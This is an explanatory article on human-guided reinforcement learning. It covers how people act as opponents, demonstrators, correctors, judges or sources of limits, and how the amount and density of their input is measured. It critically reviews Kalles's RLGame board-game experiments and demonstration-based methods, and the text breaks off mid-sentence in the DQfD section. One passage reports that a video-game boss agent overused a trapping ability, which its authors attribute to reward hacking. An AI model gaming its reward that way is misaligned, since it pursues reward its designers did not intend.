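# Human-guided reinforcement learning: how the amount and density of human involvement affects what agents learn

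## How people take part in an agent's training, and how their part is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a road or a workbench, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that earned higher rewards. The agent can learn this way without human help, but people often play against it, show it how to do the task, take the controls when it goes wrong, grade its behaviour or forbid some of its actions. Their time is expensive, so researchers want to know how much of it an agent needs, and whether human involvement below some minimum brings little or no gain.

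Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that even in textbook reinforcement learning, somebody has to define the states, the actions and the reward before an agent can learn. So in a run with "no human involvement", people still set the task, but they supply no play, recordings or judgements for the agent to learn from.

### Trial and error in a small game

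In noughts and crosses, the state is the position on the board when the agent is to move, and an action is a choice of empty square. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, usually by giving each one a probability. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and every move before the last earns 0. Because the reward comes so late, the agent keeps updating an estimate of each state's value, which is the total reward still to come under its current policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that reward measures immediate performance, while value measures performance over the long run.

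One standard way to improve the estimates is temporal-difference learning, which Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, writes as

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α is a small step size. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86.

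Suppose α is 0.1, γ is 1 and every value starts at 0. When the agent first wins a game, the value of the state before the winning move rises to 0.1 and nothing else changes. If the agent wins again by the same route, that value rises to 0.19 and the value of the state before it rises to 0.01. Each further win by this route spreads credit one move closer to the opening. The policy improves too, because the agent now prefers moves that lead to states with higher values. But if it always took the highest-valued move, it would repeat the first route that happened to work, so it also needs exploration, which means trying actions that do not look best. A common method is to take the best-looking action nine times in ten and a random one otherwise.

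The agent needs an opponent too, and in self-play the opponent is a copy of the agent. Plaat says this puts the lessons in a sensible order, because the opponent starts out as weak as the learner, which makes the early games easy, and the two get stronger together. Agents can become very strong this way without human involvement. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the professional Go player Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from 160,000 games by strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger than AlphaGo after playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days.

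A reward is sparse when it arrives only after a long series of correct actions. Rewards in noughts and crosses are not sparse, because even random players finish within nine moves and one of them often wins. But if a robot must choose correctly among four actions ten times in a row before it sees any reward, random exploration succeeds about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Until then, the update rule receives only zero rewards. A little human help can make a large difference when rewards are sparse.

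In all but very small problems, there are too many states for the agent to store a separate value for each, so a neural network computes the values or the policy. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures its error. Many systems save past steps in a replay buffer and draw a small random batch from it for each adjustment.

### Five roles for a person

*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) sorts human input by the component it alters: the reward function, the policy, the exploration or the value function. Sorting by what the person does reflects their effort more closely, and five roles cover most methods.

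A person who joins as an **opponent or partner** changes only which states the agent encounters, since a human opponent plays moves that a copy of the agent would not. The reward and the loss stay the same, and the agent still chooses its own actions.

A **demonstrator** performs the task, and the recording is called a demonstration. The designer can put the recorded steps in the replay buffer, where they serve as extra experience and may include the first reward available in training. Alternatively, the designer can add a term to the loss, −log π(a|s), which is large when the policy π gives a low probability to the action a that the human took in state s. Training on that term alone is called behaviour cloning and needs no reward.

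A **corrector** watches the agent work and takes control when it goes wrong. This intervention replaces the agent's action and so changes the states that follow. Methods differ in how they use the resulting data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a robot-training system, HIL-SERL, that stores each corrective step with both the demonstrations and the agent's own experience. According to *BEE* (2026), other methods give corrections extra weight in the loss or treat the takeover itself as information about reward or value. The method in *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions to steer the policy update directly.

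A **judge** leaves the acting to the agent and grades its behaviour, either by evaluative feedback, such as pressing a "good" or "bad" button, or by a comparison, which means choosing the better of two pieces of behaviour. The same judgement has different effects depending on where the algorithm uses it, and *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes four places. A designer can add βH to the reward, where H is the judgement and β is its strength, and the update rule then carries it back to earlier states. If the designer adds βH to the action's value estimate instead, the judgement applies only to that action. The judgement can also adjust the policy, or it can influence only the current choice of action without changing anything the agent has learned.

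A reward model is a network that learns to predict human judgements and then supplies the reward. It can grade every step of training after people have graded very few. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) surveys work in which human feedback amounted to as little as 1% of the agent's actions. *CueLearner* (2025) describes a similar way to extend demonstrations and advice, in which a second policy imitates the teacher and covers states on which the teacher never commented.

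Finally, a person can be a **source of limits**. A veto blocks an action before it reaches the environment. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the person cancels the move, leaves the agent on its square and gives it a reward of −200 or worse, at least as bad as the lava itself. The agent learns to avoid the pit without falling in, and its data contains no sign that a person was involved. Other limits work through the loss. Designers fit a fixed anchor policy to human data, then add a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the anchor. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent can depart from human habits, but only where the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

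### Amount and density

The amount of human involvement is the total human input over a training run, measured in games, labels, demonstrations or hours. Its density is the share of training experience, or of training updates, that comes from a human. Ten human games are the same amount in a run of 100 games as in a run of 100,000, but the density falls from 10% to 0.01%. This distinction matters for the claim that there is a minimum level of human involvement, which goes back to board-game experiments from 2006. In those experiments, reported in *Player co-modelling in a strategy board game*, Kalles cut the number of human games from 50 to 5 alongside 5,000 games of self-play, so amount and density both fell tenfold.

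Amounts of human involvement are hard to compare across roles. Zhang and colleagues note that a demonstrator has to be able to do the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise good work. But a judgement of "bad" only rules out one action and leaves the agent to search for a better one, so it gives less information than a demonstration, which supplies the action itself. The tenth hour of supervision is also not worth the same as the first. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2026) list fatigue, delay and the high cost of human presence among the limits on how long supervised training can run.

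Density is ambiguous in a different way, because human data can make up different shares of the data the agent collects, the batches it trains on, and the total weight in the loss. Suppose a robot arm trains for 1,000,000 steps at ten steps per second, which takes about 28 hours. A person controls the arm for 1,000 of those steps, or 100 seconds. The system stores the human steps separately and draws half of every 256-step batch from them. Because the person was clumsy, the designer multiplies the loss on each human step by 0.01.

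| Density | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human share of collected experience | 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Human share of each training batch | 128 ÷ 256 | 50% |
| Weight of human data in the loss | 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 128) | about 1% |

Each figure is a fair measure of how much of this training was human, and the largest is 500 times the smallest. Only the human share of collected experience takes people's time to raise. A designer can raise the batch share or the loss weight by changing a line of code, but this adds no new information. By the end of this run, training draws each human step about 1,000 times as often as one of the agent's own, and a network can memorise such a small set. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) found that the best share of demonstrations in training was surprisingly small but not zero, and suggested overfitting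 as the reason. Even the loss weight is only a rough guide to influence, because a step that the network already predicts well hardly changes it, whatever the step's weight.

Studies of takeovers usually report the intervention rate, the share of collected training steps in which the human is in control. This rate can be high. In *MILE* (2025), it was around 30–40% in a study with ten participants and a real robot.

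### What more effort can buy

An agent's competence could vary with human effort in several ways. It may rise steadily, with each hour of help adding as much as the last. Returns are likely to diminish where the first few demonstrations get the agent started and later ones mostly repeat them. There may be a threshold, with no gain until effort passes some level, possibly in sparse-reward tasks where the agent must see every stage at least once. Competence may also peak and then fall, because a helper who prevents every mistake leaves the agent with no practice at recovering from one.

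Human guidance does not seem to speed up learning in every case, although Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest that arguably any algorithm finds a good policy faster with human knowledge in it. In *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) had a simulated teacher undo the mistakes of robot arms at frequencies from never to almost always. Depending on the arm and the stage of training, more frequent correction improved performance, helped only up to a point, or made performance worse. On an arm with seven joints, near-constant correction left the agent far behind the unaided one for most of training, yet its best result was slightly better. The teacher followed a simple distance rule that is sometimes wrong, so a thoughtful person might not cause the same harm. Because the effect of feedback frequency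 changed during training, measuring it at only one point can clearly misrepresent it.

To tell the shapes apart, an experimenter has to give every run the same total number of steps and updates, or extra human games will also be extra practice. The people should be equally skilled, and the agents should take the final tests without help. Each condition also needs several runs from different random starting points; Harnack and colleagues used 20. They tuned their learning settings for the agent without a teacher, so their results show what help would add to an existing system, but not how well the agent could do at each frequency of help with settings tuned for it.

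If N of the T games in a training run involve a human, the amount of human involvement is N and the density is N/T. Experimenters cannot change only one of N, T and N/T. With T fixed, raising the amount also raises the density. With N fixed, lowering the density makes the run longer. Experimenters can address this by using a grid of runs that varies both N and T, and testing the agent at several points along each run.

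A threshold can also be an artefact of how success is measured. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and increasing human help raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 65%, 80% and then 95%. The success rate on the whole task then rises from 0.1% to 1.3%, 11% and 60%. Skill at each step grew evenly, but an experimenter who counts only complete successes sees almost no improvement at first and then a large increase. Scoring partial progress as well guards against this.

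### Competence and compatibility

Competence is how well an agent scores on a task, and compatibility is how well its way of doing the task fits the people around it. An agent can be fully competent without being compatible at all. For example, suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and both earn 1 if each keeps to its own left or each keeps to its own right, and 0 otherwise. An agent trained by self-play, without human input, may learn either convention, and either one earns 1 against a copy of itself. But an agent that learned to keep left scores 0 on a road where people keep right. More self-play cannot fix this because the reward doesn't favour either side, but a recording of a single human driver would be enough to show which side to use.

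Sometimes an agent lacks information about the preferences of particular people. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe a household robot that arrives already competent from training in general environments but must still learn where its new owners want things stowed and which behaviours they want it to avoid. Practice at stowing does not teach it these preferences. To measure an agent's compatibility with people, an experimenter has to pair it with them or compare its choices with theirs. If cars were tested only with copies of themselves, one that keeps left and one that keeps right would score the same.

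## Human games mixed into self-play: the board-game experiments

The simplest way for a person to take part in an agent's training is to play against it. Dimitris Kalles, of the Hellenic Open University in Patras, spent more than a decade using a small strategy game called RLGame to study how this affects agents that otherwise learn by self-play. The claim that there is a minimum level of human involvement comes from a tournament between RLGame agents.

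### The game and the learning rule

Two players, White and Black, start from opposite corners of a square board. *Examples as Interaction* (Kalles and Fykouras, 2009) describes an eight-by-eight board with ten pawns per player and a two-by-two base in each player's corner. A player wins by moving a pawn into the enemy base and loses by running out of pawns. Pawns move one square at a time, horizontally or vertically, onto an empty square, and they may never move closer to their own base. They may move back and forth at the same distance from it, so weak players can wander for hundreds of moves, although a direct route to the enemy base takes only ten. A pawn that cannot move leaves the board, and if no square next to a base is free, all the pawns still inside that base leave too.

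An RLGame agent is a pair of neural networks, one for White and one for Black, that play each other in self-play. For each possible move, the program feeds the network 66 numbers, 56 for the squares outside the bases and ten for facts such as whether a pawn has entered the enemy base. A layer of 33 hidden units turns these into one output, the estimated chance of winning. *Reinforcement Learning* describes the same kind of estimate in TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program. To explore, RLGame makes a random move one time in ten.

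A win earns 100 and a loss −100. Whenever the number of pawns changes, each player also gets a reward between −100 and 100 based on who has more pawns left. Kalles reports in *On Measuring the Impact of Human Actions in the Machine Learning* that he first kept this second reward between −1 and 1, and that Black improved more clearly once captures counted for as much as the result.

RLGame learns by TD(0.5), a variant of temporal-difference learning that passes part of each correction back to earlier positions. After every move, the program computes the usual error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). It then corrects the latest position by the full amount, the one before it by half, the one before that by a quarter, and so on:

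V(sₖ) ← V(sₖ) + α × 0.5ᵏ × δ

Here sₖ is the position k moves before the latest one, and γ is 1. Suppose that α is 0.1, all values start at 0 and White wins in ten moves without any captures. The error at the end is 100, so the value of White's last position rises by 10, the one before it by 5 and the one before that by 2.5. The opening position gains only 10 ÷ 512, or about 0.02. The network therefore learns a good deal about the end of the game and almost nothing about the beginning. Every correction also shifts weights that all positions share, so thousands of later games can undo what the network learned from a few earlier ones.

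### The tournament behind the claim of a minimum

Kalles trained his agents in batches of five stages. In each stage, the agent played 1,000 games against itself and ten against a person, who always played White. To save the trainer's time, he cut the human games from ten per stage to one in two of the batches. Pupils in the 2009 study took a little under two and a half minutes over a typical game. At that speed, the 50 human games in a full batch take about two hours, and the five in a reduced batch take about twelve minutes.

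Four batches then played a tournament. Batches 9 and 13 had started from untrained networks, while batches 12 and 16 had started from networks already trained on 5,000 games of self-play. For each pair of batches, the White network of one played 1,000 games against the Black network of the other, and then the batches swapped colours for another 1,000. Each batch played 6,000 games in total. In the table, "net wins" means wins minus losses.

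| Batch | Self-play games | Human games | Density | Net wins | Average moves per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | +1,006 | 284 |
| 12 | 5,000 before the first human game, then 5,000 | 50 | 0.5% | +712 | 286 |
| 13 | 5,000 | 5 | 0.1% | −1,226 | 438 |
| 16 | 5,000 before the first human game, then 5,000 | 5 | 0.05% | −492 | 375 |

Kalles called the two batches with five human games "abysmally low in performance". He explained that when human games are too rare, the self-play between them erases their effect. In the body of the paper, he wrote that there "may be" a lowest acceptable rate of human involvement. In the abstract, he made the stronger claim that the experiments demonstrate a minimum level "beyond which no learning really occurs", where "beyond" has to mean "below". He noticed that the better batches tended to play shorter games, although the reward does not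 favour speed.

The scores support the view that more human games helped. Both batches with 50 human games beat both batches with five. Batch 9 beat batch 13 by 1,022 games to 978 and batch 16 by 1,164 to 836, while batch 12 beat batch 13 by 1,520 to 480 and batch 16 by 1,153 to 847. But this is weak evidence, because with only four batches, the two with more human games would finish in the top two places by chance one time in six.

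These scores are much weaker evidence of "no learning". Every win for one batch is a loss for another, so the four totals must sum to zero, and some batch had to finish with a negative total even if all four agents were excellent. Kalles would have had to match batches 13 and 16 against untrained networks to show that they had learned nothing, and against agents trained by self-play alone to show that their five human games had no effect. The tournament included neither kind of opponent. He did train agents by self-play alone for other experiments, but he reports no match between one of them and an agent that had played people. To support the view that self-play alone gives weaker agents, he cites preliminary results from Kalles and Ntoutsi (2002), *Interactive verification of game design and playing strategies*, which showed the effect of human play through selected games.

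Kalles's other argument that batches 13 and 16 were weak is that they scored nearly evenly against each other and their games were long. An even score between two agents trained in the same way doesn't show that either is weak, since two experts would also score evenly. The length of the games is better evidence. They averaged 657 moves with one pairing of colours and 380 with the other, so the agents clearly wandered a lot. But even the best batch averaged 284 moves, in a game that a direct march can win in ten. Kalles wrote that his system was still far from playing moderately well, and that its best achievement was fairly good defence.

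The effect of sparse human play looks less consistent when the totals are split by colour. Batch 13's White network did about as well as those of batches 9 and 12, and only its Black network was weak. In batch 16 the White network was the weak one. It lost all three of its matches, while the Black network won all three, with between 58% and 66% of the games. Black won nine of the tournament's twelve matches, so these wins are not remarkable, but an agent that had learned nothing would probably not have managed them. A single match also accounts for much of the gap between batches 12 and 13. Batch 12's White network beat batch 13's Black network by 917 games to 83, and without that result batch 12 would fall from +712 to −122 and batch 13 would rise from −1,226 to −392.

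The results also don't follow density closely. Batch 16 finished higher than batch 13 and won their match by 1,071 to 929, although it had half the density and should have done worse if dilution alone determined the results. Its extra self-play may have helped, but the same increase did not help batch 12 against batch 9.

### Fewer human games, or a smaller share of them?

Amount and density both fell between batches 9 and 13, so the tournament cannot show which mattered. Batch 5, an agent Kalles had trained earlier, gives some indication. Each of its stages had ten human games and 10,000 games of self-play instead of 1,000, so it had as many human games as batch 9 (50) but the same density as batch 13 (0.1%).

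Batch 5 lost to an agent trained exactly like batch 9 by only 936 games to 1,064, so a tenfold fall in density made very little difference when the number of human games was held constant. This could mean that the number of human games matters more than their share, or that dilution did real harm and 45,000 additional practice games made up for most of it. Kalles does not report a match between batches 5 and 13, which would have been informative because they had equal density but very different numbers of human games. Batch 13 lost to batch 9 by even less than batch 5 did, so the evidence against using five human games comes mainly from batch 13's results against batch 12.

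Each condition in the tournament appears to have had only one training run, so we can't tell how much of this was chance. *On Measuring the Impact* describes a second version of batches 5 and 8, with stages of 1,000 games, but these are almost certainly the same agents as batches 9 and 12 under different numbers. The two matches have identical scores, 426–574 and 109–891, and identical average numbers of moves. A match of 1,000 games measures quite precisely how two particular pairs of networks compare, but not how different the networks would have been if Kalles had trained them again from other random starting points.

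Even with many runs, testing two levels of human involvement could not establish a minimum, because two points fit a steady rise or diminishing returns just as well as a threshold. An experimenter would need to test agents with no human games and agents at several levels above that. The RLGame tournament tentatively suggests that 50 human games were better than five in this game with this learning rule. In their later summary in *Examples as Interaction*, Kalles and Fykouras say only that sessions of ten human games would be preferable to sessions of one.

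### When the person plays

The experiments provide more evidence about timing. Kalles tested whether it is better to bring in a person at the start or after the agent has practised alone. Batch 5 began with untrained networks. Batch 8 had the same number of human games, in the same pattern, but began with networks that had already played 50,000 games of self-play. Batch 8 lost to batch 5 despite having twice as much practice. The same happened with shorter stages, as the first two rows of the table show. All of these agents had 50 human games, and the scores are totals from both pairings of colours.

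| Match | Games won |
|---|---|
| Long stages: untrained start (batch 5) v. self-play first (batch 8) | 1,185–815 |
| Short stages: untrained start (batch 9) v. self-play first (batch 12) | 1,317–683 |
| Untrained start: short stages (batch 9) v. long stages (batch 5) | 1,064–936 |
| Self-play first: short stages (batch 12) v. long stages (batch 8) | 1,469–531 |

Kalles calls this "knowledge inertia". Two networks that play only each other settle into habits that work in those games. These habits can be very inefficient, but once thousands of games have reinforced them, a handful of human games is not enough to replace them. An untrained network has no such habits, so the first human games shape the play that self-play then builds on.

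An agent with more self-play also has a lower density of human games, so inertia and dilution predict the same result here. Kalles designed a cleaner test. His batches 21 and 22 had equal numbers of self-play and human games and differed only in order, with self-play first in one and human games first in the other. However, he reports his wider set of matches as ratios scaled to be at least 1, so they show how one-sided a match was but not which agent won.

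The two lower rows of the table show the effect of how long the agent plays itself between games with the person. Agents trained in stages of 1,000 self-play games did better than those trained in stages of 10,000, despite having a tenth of the practice. The margin was narrow for agents that began untrained and wide for those that began with self-play. Kalles thinks that long stretches of self-play lead the networks into unpromising lines of play and dilute what they learned from the person. He recommends spacing the human games closely enough that the agent does not forget, but far enough apart that the lessons do not overlap. He also says that the amount of human involvement matters less than how a given amount is spread, which conflicts slightly with the claim that a minimum is needed.

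Batch 8 also provides the closest thing to a control group in these studies. After 50,000 games of self-play, Kalles continued training the same networks in two ways. With self-play alone, White's early advantage over Black shrank until the two were evenly matched. With ten human games before each further 10,000, White's advantage grew immediately. Human games therefore had a visible effect even though they made up only 0.05% of all the games these networks had played, the same density as in batch 16. They changed the balance between White and Black but did not make the agent strong, and batch 8 lost to all three of the other agents Kalles matched it with.

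### Why the person's opponent learned more

With short stages, Black usually benefited more than White, even though the person always played White. Batch 9's Black network won 891 of 1,000 games against batch 12's White network and 933 of 1,000 against batch 8's.

Kalles explains this by where the games end. When a person playing White wins, the last moves take place around Black's base. The penalty for losing halves with each step back from the end, so it falls mainly on the relatively few positions just before the defeat. Black meets these positions repeatedly and soon learns to defend its base. White has the harder job of finding a way across the whole board, and once the person leaves, it has to do so against a trained defender.

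The program also made poor use of the person's moves as White. The White network observed every human move, but it learned only when a reward or penalty arrived and was never trained to choose the same moves. Kalles points out that the program could have updated the network each time the human move differed from the one the network would have recommended. That would have been close to behaviour cloning and would have produced many more updates from the same 50 games. Because the person in RLGame served fully as an opponent for Black but only partly as a demonstrator for White, the number of games needed here is a poor guide to how many are needed when a program learns from each human move.

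The same pattern appeared when the tutor was a program. A minimax player searches several moves ahead and picks the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent will also play its best. Kalles and Fykouras recall that minimax tutors playing as White trained Black by forcing it to lose, and that when the tutor left, Black overwhelmed White until White adapted. In *A Pendulum Effect of Expert Playing in Games*, Kalles and Kanellopoulos (2014) even said that the best sign of a tutor's effectiveness is the improvement of the tutored player's opponent.

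In Kalles's earliest batches, however, which had long stages and tiny rewards for captures, White dominated throughout. He had the person lose on purpose in either five or all ten of the games in each stage. Black improved only when the person lost all ten, and the only improvement was that White needed more moves to beat it. An agent's gain from human opponents depends on the reward and the practice between human games, as well as on the number of human games.

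### Narrow and varied opponents

An agent encounters fewer new situations in fifty games along the same route than in fifty different games. In most of his experiments, Kalles had the person follow a narrow plan, moving a pawn up the left side of the board, then right, and into Black's base from the side. In later batches, the person followed a broad plan. In eight of the ten games in each stage, they took different, roughly parallel routes that together covered the board. In the last two games of each stage, they brought out a second pawn and played through the centre.

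Kalles believes that the broad plan gave self-play many more useful lines to explore. His evidence is that a match between two agents trained on it lasted about three times as many moves as the equivalent match between agents trained on the narrow plan. But elsewhere in the same paper he takes long games as a sign of aimless play, so it is unclear why a longer match should indicate more useful lines here. Playing agents trained on the broad plan against agents trained on the narrow one would be a better test than comparing game lengths.

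Epstein (1994), in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, provides independent support for the general idea. She tested several kinds of trainer for board-game programs and found that repeatedly leading a program down the same few paths prepared it poorly for the variations it met later, even when the paths were of high quality. Adding variety through random moves was unreliable, and programs that directed their own training could overlook important situations. A mixture of expert guidance and the program's own practice, which she called lesson and practice training, was particularly effective. Kalles's batches combine guidance and practice in much the same way, but with far less guidance.

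Some games are varied even without a human player. Kalles compares the disturbance a human opponent causes to the effect of dice in backgammon. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro compared two backgammon networks, one trained on an expert's choices of move and one trained by self-play, and the self-play network eventually overtook the other. RLGame has no dice, so the only comparable disturbance in self-play comes from the random moves the program makes to explore.

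### Many teachers

Using several people could compensate for one person's narrow style and would also spread the work. Kalles and Fykouras tried this at a Greek high school with 20 pupils, aged about 13, and 12 teachers of subjects from mathematics to art. Each played 40 games, with no self-play in between, against an agent that started with untrained networks. Kalles and Fykouras told them to try to win and to teach the computer, and explained that it learns from wins, losses and captured pawns.

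Most people marched straight to the enemy base. Their games averaged between 10 and 12 moves, when 10 is the minimum, so their agents saw little else. Some agents learned this attack very well. One teacher's White network reached the final of a knockout tournament among the teachers' agents, where it won 785 of 1,000 games in an average of ten moves. None of the agents in the 2006 tournament came near that speed, although they had played thousands more games. The comparison is loose, since the opponents were different and the networks kept learning during matches, but it shows that 40 human games with no self-play can produce an effective attack.

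Merging what different people had taught the networks was difficult. Kalles and Fykouras held a second knockout tournament rather than combining the networks directly. The winner of each match advanced with its networks as that match had changed them. The overall winner had therefore learned something from each opponent it had met, and they treated it as a synthesis of the group.

The pupils' merged agent beat 12 of the 20 agents that individual pupils had trained and lost heavily to the other eight. The teachers' merged agent lost to all 12 of the individual teachers' agents, and only two of those matches were close. Kalles and Fykouras concluded that merging immature players makes them worse. Each player had learned the values of only a small part of the game, and corrections learned in one part disturbed the values in another.

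Kalles and Fykouras then let the teachers' merged agent play itself for another 10,000 games. Afterwards it beat its earlier version by 1,314 games to 686. It also beat the pupils' merged agent by 1,048 to 952, having lost to it by 913 to 1,087 before the additional self-play. They write that the pupils' agent had "overwhelmed" the teachers' agent in the earlier match, which makes the change sound larger than it was.

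Merging worked much better with agents trained by minimax tutors. Kalles and Fykouras used five tutors, which searched one to nine moves ahead. The merged agent beat all five agents it came from, four of them comfortably. It also beat the pupils' merged agent by 1,159 to 838 and the teachers' by 1,337 to 663.

One reading is that the minimax tutors' lessons conflict less because the tutors are consistent and people are not. But the tutors may also have been better players, and their tournament was shorter because there were five of them instead of 12 or 20. The human results are also hard to interpret because, after its 40 human games, a merged agent played 1,000 games with each colour against other agents in every round. Those games alone could have made it lose what it had learned from people, even if all the teachers had taught the same thing. To separate forgetting from conflict, Kalles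 and Fykouras would have needed to give a single person's agent the same number of further games against a copy of itself. However, the teachers' agent improved with more self-play, which suggests that forgetting was not the only problem.

Thirty-two people played 1,280 games between them, far more than the 50 in any of Kalles's earlier batches, but pooling their efforts often produced a worse agent than one person could train in 40 games. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to divide training among many people. The total amount of human involvement is a poor measure of its effect on the agent when the learning method cannot combine contributions from different people.

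### A comparison with pure self-play

Erdész and Troll (2025), in *Making the boss smarter*, compared self-play alone with self-play preceded by human games, which the RLGame tournament did not do. Their agent was the final enemy, or boss, in a video game in which the player fights through a series of rooms. It could move, attack, retreat to heal and use special abilities, including a "black hole" that holds the player in place. One version trained entirely by self-play, against its own earlier versions. The other fought human players for its first 30,000 steps and then switched to self-play. The training curves run to about 500,000 steps, so human play made up around 6% of the second version's experience.

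The agent that started with human play stabilized sooner. Its policy loss, which Erdész and Troll use as a sign of how stable the strategy is, quickly fell to about 0.04, while the self-play agent's fluctuated and began to improve only after several hundred thousand steps. The agent that started with human play also maintained its Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses, while the self-play agent's rating gradually declined. Erdész and Troll conclude that early human play produced the stronger opponent.

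These measurements are weaker than they look. A low policy loss shows that training has become steady, which can happen even when the agent plays badly. During self-play, each agent's rating came from matches against its own last ten saved versions, so the two ratings are not on the same scale. Erdész and Troll report no match between the two agents, which would have been the obvious test.

They did ask ten semi-professional players to fight both agents. Seven (nine, according to another passage in the paper) considered the agent with human training the more advanced strategist. But the players enjoyed fighting it much less. They rated it 2.6 out of 5 for enjoyment and 4 for frustration, compared with 4 and 2.4 for the self-play agent, and seven of the ten preferred the self-play agent as the game's boss. Six complained that the agent with human training used its black hole too often. Erdész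 and Troll attribute this to reward hacking, meaning the agent had found a way to collect reward that its designers did not intend.

There was only one agent of each kind, so this habit could come from the human games or just as easily be an accident of that training run. If the human games caused it, trapping a human player may have worked early in training, and self-play may then have reinforced it. Early contact with people did not make the agent seem very human. The players rated its realism at 3.1 out of 5, against 2.6 for the self-play agent, and six of the ten thought that neither agent fought like a person.

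## Demonstrations: how a few recordings can open up a task

RLGame's White network learned little from most of the person's moves, but methods that learn from demonstrations can reuse each recorded step many times. The recordings are most valuable when rewards are sparse, because they can contain a success that the agent would almost never reach by chance.

### Why random exploration fails

Suppose the first reward requires 20 correct choices in a row, each from four actions, instead of the ten in the earlier robot example. Random choices succeed about once in 4²⁰ (1.1 × 10¹²) attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, the first success would take about 35 years on average, and the agent would learn nothing until then. A faster computer would not help much, since ten more moves would multiply the wait by about a million.

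Few real tasks are this strict, but some come close. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb up again to reach the first key, which is only the first reward in a long game. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of completing each part. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimate that an agent taking random actions gets this reward about once every half a million steps.

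### Starting near the end of one demonstration

Salimans and Chen used a demonstration to choose where the agent starts. In the 20-move task, a person would record one success, and the simulator would save the state before each move. Training begins one move from the end. The agent has a one in four chance of picking the right action, so it succeeds after about four attempts and learns to prefer that action. The simulator then starts it two moves from the end. The agent has already learned the final move, so it needs only about four more attempts to find the new one. After 20 of these stages and about 80 attempts, the agent can do the whole task.

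This assumes that the agent learns each action from a single success. If it needed 100 successes for each, it would still need no more than about 8,000 attempts. The early stages are also short, since an attempt that starts k moves from the end takes at most k moves. With four attempts per stage, the total is at most 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 840 moves. This total grows with the square of the task's length, whereas the number of moves random search needs grows exponentially. Salimans and Chen confirmed both patterns in a simple simulated task in which the agent walks along a cliff and one of its two actions at each step makes it fall.

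For Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers recorded one demonstration of about 15 minutes. They were novices at the game, so they used a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and they finished with 71,500 points. Then 1,024 copies of the agent practised in parallel, starting from a point in the demonstration. That point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of the copies matched the demonstrator's score over the rest of the game. After about 50 billion frames, the agent scored 74,500. The best earlier agent in their comparison that trained without a demonstration had scored 6,600.

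At 60 frames per second, 15 minutes of play is 54,000 frames, or about one human frame for every million frames of training. The program used these frames to set the starting states and to fill the agent's short-term memory, but excluded them from the training updates. The demonstration still raised the score from a few thousand points to more than 70,000.

Other researchers had already started agents from recorded states, but without moving the starting point gradually backwards. Salimans and Chen found this gradual movement vital for getting any benefit. In *Backplay* (2018), which independently developed a similar method, an agent could learn the best possible policy from a suboptimal demonstration.

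However, the method needs a simulator that can restore any saved state, which is impossible with a real robot. Training also took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma’s Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), the announcement of the result, mentions that some runs never converged. The trained agent was fragile, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated a quarter of its actions. The method worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall, so its success on Montezuma’s Revenge doesn't show that one demonstration is enough for sparse-reward tasks in general.

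### Learning from a mixed store of experience

Most methods do not rewind the world. They put the demonstrations in the training data instead, next to the agent's own experience. The network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and training proceeds as follows:

1. The designer fills one replay buffer with the human steps. Each entry holds a state s, the action a that the person took, the reward r and the next state s′.
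2. The agent acts with its current policy and saves its own steps, in the same format, in a second buffer.
3. For each update, the program draws a batch of steps. Each one comes from the human buffer with probability ρ and from the agent's buffer otherwise. This probability is the demo ratio.
4. For each step in the batch, the program computes a target, y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in the next state.
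5. The program adjusts the network to make (y − Q(s, a))² smaller, and the cycle returns to the second step.

The target doesn't depend on who chose the action, so human and agent steps can go in the same batch. If a demonstration ends with a reward, credit spreads back through its moves as it did in noughts and crosses, even though the agent has not yet succeeded itself. The agent then favours the human's route and can explore from there.

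The maximum in the fourth step is the weak point because it includes actions that nobody has tried. The network has to estimate their values without any recorded results. If one estimate is much too high, the maximum selects it, and the error spreads to earlier states. The agent can correct this by trying the action and saving the poor result. The demonstrations contain no such result, so training on them alone leaves the error in place.

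### Three ways to set the human share

The main methods differ in how they guard against these errors and in how much of each batch they give to the human.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced a method called DQfD. It trains on the demonstrations before the agent takes its first action, and it adds a term to the loss:

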